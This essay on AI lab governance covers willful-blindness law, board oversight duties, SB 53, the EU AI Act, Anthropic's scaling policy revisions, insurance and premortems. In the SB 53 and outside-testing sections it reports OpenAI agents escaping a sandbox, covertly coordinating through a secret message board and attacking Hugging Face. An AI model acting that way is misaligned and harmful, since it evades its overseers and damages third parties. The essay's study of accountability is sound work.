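US courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so avoiding information may not protect a company in court. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a Hong Kong company, Pentalpha, that had copied a French firm's deep fryer. Pentalpha had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, so it carried no US patent marking. The company then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied the design, and he missed the French firm's patent. The Court could see no motive for this silence except to let Pentalpha deny knowledge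 later.

The Court ruled that a person is willfully blind, and so counts as knowing a fact, if two things are true:

1. The person believes there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The person takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Neither recklessness nor negligence meets this standard. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, while a negligent person should have known of the risk but did not.

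Most lab leaders who avoided a safety test would probably escape this rule. A leader who thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous does not believe that danger is highly probable, although 10% is ample reason to check when many lives are at stake. A leader who never orders the test may also have taken no deliberate action. The rule better fits an executive who is nearly sure that a model can help people make weapons and tells staff not to send the results. Even then, the rule matters only if some other law makes the executive's knowledge relevant.

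Justice Kennedy dissented, writing that "Willful blindness is not knowledge". He pointed out that someone can think something is highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also suggested that blame might depend on a person's reasons for staying blind, which courts would find hard to establish.

Liability for deliberate ignorance addresses strategic ignorance by removing the legal advantage of not knowing. It may do little for leaders who avoid information because they dread what they would learn, since the threat of a lawsuit gives them another thing to avoid thinking about. Liability for recklessness would cover more leaders, including some who put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but it could also punish people who honestly thought the risk was small. The case does not show whether either kind of liability makes companies investigate risks more thoroughly.

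### What directors have to ask

Company directors can have a duty to seek information even when they suspect nothing. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps it informed of the company's central risks, and then monitor that system. *A Director’s Duty of Oversight after Marchand in “Caremark” Case* (Markel, Morduchowitz and Catalano, 2022) traces this duty to a 1996 ruling about the company Caremark.

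In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed shareholders to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had infected customers with listeria, killing some of them. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety and for several years had not received official notices of problems. In 2021, a Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two fatal crashes. Courts scrutinize "mission critical" risks especially closely, and they might well treat losing control of an AI model as one for a frontier lab.

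This duty could help with warnings that fail to reach senior decision makers, as happened at NASA. It does little about motivated discounting, because directors who receive an alarming report, discuss it in good faith and wrongly decide that all is well are usually safe from liability.

Shareholders also rarely win these cases. The Caremark court called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. In 2021, a court dismissed a claim against Marriott's directors over cybersecurity because they had at least tried to set up a reasonable system. Successful claims have often relied on a company's own minutes, which showed that the board had not discussed the danger. Markel and colleagues therefore advise boards to record their discussions of risk, though this might improve the minutes without improving the discussions. These rulings show which lawsuits can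 proceed, but not whether the duty leads to fewer disasters.

### Reports without punishment

Employees often learn of a danger before the board does, and may keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. Whistleblower laws ban retaliation to remove that fear. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A programmer who discovers a danger while working on something else may therefore have no protection under this law.

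SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for these employees and to share its reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. That makes it harder for senior people to claim that nobody told them. There is little evidence yet on how well either measure works. Coxon and Turner testified publicly only after leaving their labs, which suggests that employees still expect to suffer for speaking. Both may have had other reasons to wait, though.

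Aviation goes further by offering people some protection from penalties in return for a report. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

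Sharing near misses is valuable because one organisation may see very few of them. Suppose each of five labs has an independent 10% chance of noticing a particular flaw this year. If they share their discoveries, each lab's chance of knowing about the flaw rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Confidential reporting is a good way to learn about mistakes that staff would otherwise hide to avoid punishment. The number of accidents it prevents is harder to measure. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft and training have also improved, and voluntary reports can't be used to work out how often each problem occurs. Ease of use probably matters too, since tiny payments roughly doubled the share of people in Malawi who collected their HIV results. An AI scheme would also have to reassure labs that rivals would not learn their trade secrets from the reports.

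### Testers the company cannot turn away

If outsiders have a right to test a model, they can do so even if the lab's leader would rather not know what they find, whether for fear of the result, a lawsuit or a delay. The leader could still ignore the findings, but other people would know about them.

Some of the best evidence for independent testing comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was often higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced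 their pollution. Testing AI models is harder because they have no single reading to compare with a legal limit.

AI companies usually decide what outsiders may see. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave access to investigators from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a board where agents left each other secret messages, and that 700 had joined the attack. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI let the investigators study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the incident.

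The investigation therefore revealed a lot about the agents but very little about the executives. To find out whether leaders had ignored earlier warnings, investigators would have needed to ask what OpenAI knew in May and who had decided to carry on. A right of access is much more useful if the testers can also choose their questions and the period they study. A duty of confidentiality would protect labs' legitimate secrets without letting labs set the limits of the inquiry.

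### What California and the European Union require

California and the European Union both use several of these designs, but the EU gives companies less discretion. The EU's AI Act sets the legal duties, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way for developers of the most capable models to comply.

| | SB 53 | AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer runs the assessments that its own framework promises | The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, and the code normally adds independent evaluators |
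| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | Report without undue delay, or within 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on critical safety risks | Protects workers more generally under a separate EU directive |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of third parties when they report on a new model. But the law sets no particular standards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

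The law's wording on models a lab uses internally comes close to the problem Matthews and Postlewaite described. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page of the state office that receives the reports, quotes the law as requiring a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must send a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. A developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. It must still keep the promises in its published framework, but it writes that framework itself.

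California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a state emergency official said the incident "did not meet the threshold". The law covers a limited set of incidents, such as deaths, injuries and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation. OpenAI's models had escaped during a test of their hacking ability, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes such tests. Reports under the law also go to the state rather than the public.

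A good argument for excluding tests is that engineers, who sometimes provoke a model to see how badly it can behave, might do so less often if they had to report every alarming result. That argument doesn't apply once the model harms someone outside the test, as it did at Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the new duty to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but perhaps not agents that secretly coordinate without leaving the lab.

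California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened a formal investigation of the break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). No developer appears to have paid a fine under SB 53. The law firm O'Melveny confirms that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, so bad publicity would probably hurt a lab more. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

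SB 53 also does not require outside audits, although the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required them every year. In September 2026 he signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system of AI auditing (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Recognising auditors does not by itself require a lab to undergo an audit. Another law from the same month, SB 1119, does require independent audits, but of child safety at companies that run companion chatbots.

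New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also calls SB 53 a critical first step. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

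The EU's rules come closer to combining a duty to test with a duty to report. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have had to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer can skip independent evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if it searches for evaluators and finds no qualified ones. The developer also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

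Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they comply. Most of the information goes to regulators. Saeri and colleagues point out that the Act's disclosure duties consist of notices to users and technical documents for regulators, so investors may still learn little about the risks a company creates. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the threat of fines makes them test more.

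### Whether hearing the case changes minds

These rules can put a warning in front of decision makers, who may still not find it convincing. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on why advanced AI might kill everyone. People chose one of seven ranges for the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

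The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median rose 20 points because it moved from one wide range to the next. Soares was also the speaker, and some of the audience may have felt they should give a higher number after hearing him, even in an anonymous survey.

The audience was far from typical. About 180 people chose to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only about half of them completed both surveys. Their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. People who avoid the subject presumably did not attend. The second survey came straight after the event, so it cannot show whether the change lasted longer than the brief drop in the canteen customers' appetite for meat.

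The talk had the most effect on people who knew little about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These groups are very small, but the results suggest that a compulsory briefing would have more effect on a newly appointed minister than on the head of a lab, who has heard the arguments many times.

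## Commitments that tie a finding to an action

For a leader who already accepts the danger, committing in advance to act on a bad test result matters more than another briefing.

The timing of a promise matters because the expected cost of stopping is lower before the test result is known. Suppose a lab promises to halt a launch if a test finds a serious flaw, which has a 10% chance. Halting would cost the lab 100, and the promise earns it trust worth 15 from customers, staff and regulators. When the lab makes the promise, the expected cost is only 10, which is less than the trust is worth. If the test finds the flaw, halting costs the full 100, and the lab has already had most of the benefit of the trust. A leader can therefore make the promise sincerely and later look for a way out. The promise is worth little unless it is hard to change and requires the lab to run the test, because otherwise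 the leader can avoid halting by not testing.

### One threshold, from test to response

Safety frameworks consist largely of such promises. The best-developed threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. It works as follows:

1. **Threshold:** A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
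2. **Test:** Anthropic tests what its models know about biology and chemistry. They now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. It also supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results.
3. **Decision:** When the evidence is unclear, Anthropic acts as if the model had crossed the threshold.
4. **Response:** The model gets a set of protections called ASL-3. They include software that blocks dangerous requests, vetting for users who are exempt from the blocks, rewards for people who find ways around them, and defences against theft of the model.
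5. **Review:** Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the protections are adequate and then inform the board.

In February 2026, Anthropic had its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, under ASL-3 protections and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under lighter ones.

This threshold is a fairly easy test of a commitment, because the protections exist and Anthropic could afford them. A model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year is a harder test. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model be able to protect it against the strongest attackers, including states. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research but does not guarantee that it will meet that standard.

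### Eight versions in under three years

Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and several changes made it less demanding. After the first year, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to leave out theft by sophisticated insiders. Other changes made the policy stricter. Since April 2026, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

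Each relaxation had a plausible reason, but so did each of NASA's decisions to accept foam strikes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also all gradually reversed their earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The biggest change was to Anthropic's commitment to pause training, on 24 February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which said the safety-level system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with its own safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the first policy as a commitment to pause if adequate protections were not ready.

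Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
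- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic decides for itself whether either situation applies, and neither applies if a careless rival is close behind. The company clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best, but this was never in doubt, since any company may stop its own work.

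Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Test results near the thresholds had been too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to implement alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic adds in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

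Anthropic says it could have kept the old promise by defining the later safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. Withdrawing the promise openly was better. But the argument about careless rivals was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and the company acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The main difference in 2026 was that keeping the promise might soon become expensive.

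Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, which gives labs more reason to weaken them. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf argued that Anthropic had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, and was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

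On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and others released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. They include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, but also Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

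The statement also says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". That is unfair to the February change, which the company announced and explained at length. It better describes what happened in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard in a footnote. The statement mainly accuses Anthropic of continuing despite knowing the danger, rather than of avoiding information about it.

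### What rivals' conduct permits

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed for rivals with weaker safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is less specific. DeepMind may make its adoption of some protections depend on what other developers do, because those protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

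OpenAI's public announcement is a useful safeguard because outsiders can check whether a rival did what OpenAI describes. Staying more protective than the rival is a weaker one. Suppose five labs each block 99% of attempts to misuse their models, and one drops to 80%. The other four could drop to 81% and still be more protective, but 19 times as many attempts would succeed against them as before. Only the condition about overall risk would rule this out, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it meets that condition.

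### Discounting the danger or racing

A lab might weaken a commitment because of motivated discounting or because it is racing other labs. If it is discounting bad news, it should come to see less danger in the same evidence. If the race is the reason, it can do less about the danger even though it still sees it clearly.

The February change looks more like a response to the race between AI labs than like self-deception. Anthropic mostly changed how it would respond to danger, and it promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as risky. A company trying to convince itself that there was no danger would have had little reason to make that promise.

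Anthropic's treatment of unclear evidence is more mixed. Two weeks before the change, it decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that a crossing was increasingly hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It resolved this doubt in its own favour, although it had resolved doubt about weapons in favour of caution. This is only weak evidence of discounting, because Anthropic gained little from the decision. Crossing the threshold would have required it to explain how it was managing the risk of misaligned models, and it published a report on sabotage anyway.

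Three kinds of evidence would be more useful:

- **Blind judgements:** Outside reviewers could judge borderline results without knowing which lab produced them or what a crossing would cost. If a lab agreed with them about cheap thresholds but found far fewer crossings of expensive ones, it would probably be discounting.
- **Timing:** A lab in a race should weaken its promises when rivals catch up. A lab that discounts bad news should reinterpret its thresholds after its own bad results, even when rivals are far behind.
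- **Reversal:** If rivals accepted binding limits, a lab that had weakened its promise because of the race should restore it.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no incident had triggered the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic acted alone, which is some evidence against the race explanation. But six weeks is short, and a company that is ahead can more easily accept such a delay.

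Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, which weakens the excuse that investors would punish a pause. But there were rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may explain the rise instead. No commitment required Anthropic to pause. Amodei said the company could extend the pause "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), so the people who want to train the model will decide when it is safe enough to start.

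### Giving someone else the power to stop

A lab could give the power to halt a launch to people who do not build or sell its products. Medical trials work much like this. In the Women's Health Initiative, a US trial of hormone treatment with 16,608 women, researchers set statistical limits for harm in advance, so nobody had to decide how many cancers were too many after seeing the number of cases. An independent board regularly checked the results. In 2002, breast cancer cases passed the limit, and the organisers stopped the trial after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5.

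AI labs would find it harder to set such a limit because there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's board and trust must approve a risk report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals would pose the danger anyway. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The trust's new powers over outside reviews help it get information but don't help it halt a launch.

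Formal authority can also fail when the people it applies to reject it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board that halted a valuable product because of a test result could face the same revolt, although the 2023 dispute was not about one. A published limit would help, because employees would have known about it when they joined.

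### Slowing down together

An agreement among labs would remove the fear of losing the lead. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Biologists set an encouraging precedent in 1974, when leading scientists asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the next year. But most of the researchers worked at universities and had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

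Agreements between companies can easily turn into cartels. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. AI labs could use the kind of agreement that lets them take more care to take less care instead, or to avoid the expense of competing.

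Six days after the labs' endorsement, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own. Amodei had foreseen this legal problem and asked the government to mediate the discussions "or at least enable" them. A law that applied to every lab would avoid the problem, and inspectors could check whether labs were complying. In November, Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own.

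### A regulator on the brokerage model

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. Under Hassabis' plan, labs would share their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would also create tests for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports. Lawfare notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop a similar proposal, which the White House was reviewing.

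The nuclear industry offers the most relevant evidence. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. They shared a strong interest in preventing another accident, which could have ruined them all wherever it happened. A government regulator could also close a plant that ignored the institute's advice. US plants have since become much safer, although new government rules also contributed.

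Industry bodies tend to fail when they cannot punish their members. After the Bhopal disaster, the US chemical industry set up a safety programme called Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members reduced pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. A voluntary AI body could attract labs that join mainly for its reputation.

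The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September has the same weakness. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government is considering giving the accord legal force.

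### Putting a price on the finding

If a lab is liable for accidents and its insurance premium depends on test results, testing saves it money only if it acts on what it finds. Suppose one model in ten has a flaw that creates a 5% chance of a $10 billion accident. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, cover for an untested model would cost $50 million. A lab that tests and shares the result would pay nothing for a sound model and $500 million for a flawed one, which also averages $50 million. Testing saves nothing if the lab launches the flawed model without fixing it. But if the lab can repair the flaw for $100 million, testing and repairing costs an average of $10 million per model, which saves $40 million.

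*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes how owners of commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters responded to rising insurance premiums by making improvements such as new roofs. The case study shows how a price can lead to action, but it has no comparison group. Insurers also know much more about storms than about AI. Tomei and colleagues point out that AI models are hard to inspect, that courts have yet to settle who is liable, and that many companies rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims across whole industries at once.

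The main weakness of insurance is that it works worst for the largest disasters. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and the damage could exceed what they and the lab can pay. Insurance could therefore make labs more careful about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face but give them little extra reason to worry about human extinction.

### Imagining the failure first

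A lab can only commit to act on a danger that somebody has thought of. In a premortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. This gives people permission to voice doubts, which some of the space shuttle Columbia's engineers did not feel able to do.

The evidence for premortems is encouraging but limited. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its drawbacks or its pros and cons. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the researchers did not follow anyone carrying out a plan.

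*Back to the Future*, a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, examined the explanations people gave for events but did not test whether those explanations were correct. Articles on management still often cite it for the claim that imagining a failure makes people 30% better at identifying its causes. The study also found that treating an outcome as certain made more difference than placing it in the past. A lab might therefore do just as well by telling its staff that the next model will escape control, and asking them how, as by asking them to imagine that it already has.

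These experiments do not show whether executives change their decisions after a premortem. A lab could test this by randomly choosing which project teams do a premortem before their launch rules are set, then comparing how many specific stopping conditions each team writes down and how often it follows them.
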